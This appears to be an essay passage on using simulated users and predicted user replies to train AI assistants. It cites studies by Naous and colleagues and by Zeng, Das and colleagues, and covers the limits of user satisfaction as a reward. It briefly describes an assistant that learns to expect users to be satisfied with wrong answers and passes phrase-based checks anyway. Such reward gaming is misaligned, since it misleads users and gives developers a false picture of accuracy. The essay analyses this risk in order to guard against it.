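Simulated users let a developer test an assistant on questions with known answers and record both whether the user leaves and whether the answer was right. But the simulated user has to leave when a real person would, and ordinary assistants are bad at this. Naous and colleagues asked several language models to play a user and end the conversation when they had what they wanted. The models scored between 1 and 15 out of 100 at matching where real people had stopped, on a scale that penalises both missed and premature endings.

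The researchers then trained a user simulator on about 344,000 WildChat conversations, with a special marker after the assistant's last answer to show that the user had left. It scored 63.5. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on maths and coding tasks with this simulator as the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user.

A developer could estimate the detection rate by counting how often such a model leaves after a wrong answer, though Naous and colleagues didn't do this. Using the same model as a judge in training would be a mistake, because it would accept the same convincing errors as the people it imitates.

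In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), the assistant itself predicts how the user will reply to its draft, and revises the draft if the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied. It shows the user the result after at most three revisions. A fixed set of rules decides whether the predicted reply sounds satisfied by checking it for certain phrases, without taking the draft into account.

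The method improved results in all three areas tested. The share of competition maths problems solved rose from 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 79.6%, and coding scores rose from 48.9% to 51.1%, a difference within the margin of error. In maths, the drafts also improved between the first version and the one shown, before the user had said anything.

But the assistant learned to predict replies from a simulated user with access to reference information about the task. The researchers also built the maths rules from replies they had labelled correct or incorrect, and most of the training reward depended on solving the task. Dissatisfaction was therefore closely tied to error. An assistant trained to predict real users could correctly predict that they would be happy with a wrong answer, and the rules would allow it.

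Zeng and colleagues also tested a penalty for the user's effort, based on the number of turns and the length of the messages. It had a hundredth of the task score's weight. Removing it raised the maths score from 79.6% to 82.2% and the coding score from 51.1% to 54.4%. These differences could be due to chance, and the penalty had no consistent effect on versions of the assistant that hadn't been trained to predict replies. Still, they are a reason to check accuracy before penalising follow-ups, even lightly.

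### Which repairs reach errors that users missed

Developers can better estimate what users thought by leaving silence unlabelled, reading complaints more carefully and weighting for who reacts. A better estimate can stop a reward from penalising useful caveats, and it can make an assistant more accurate where users are good judges. But none of these repairs can identify an error that the user didn't notice. Realistic simulated users can't either, unless the developer already knows the right answers.

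Correctness checks, random audits and later outcomes can catch those errors because they add information the user lacked when she left, but they are easier to get in some fields than in others. Tests are easiest to write for code, where users already catch many mistakes, and later outcomes are clearest for purchases and bookings. For questions about history, law or medicine, where a user's silence is the weakest evidence of accuracy, a developer will often have to pay someone who knows the answer.
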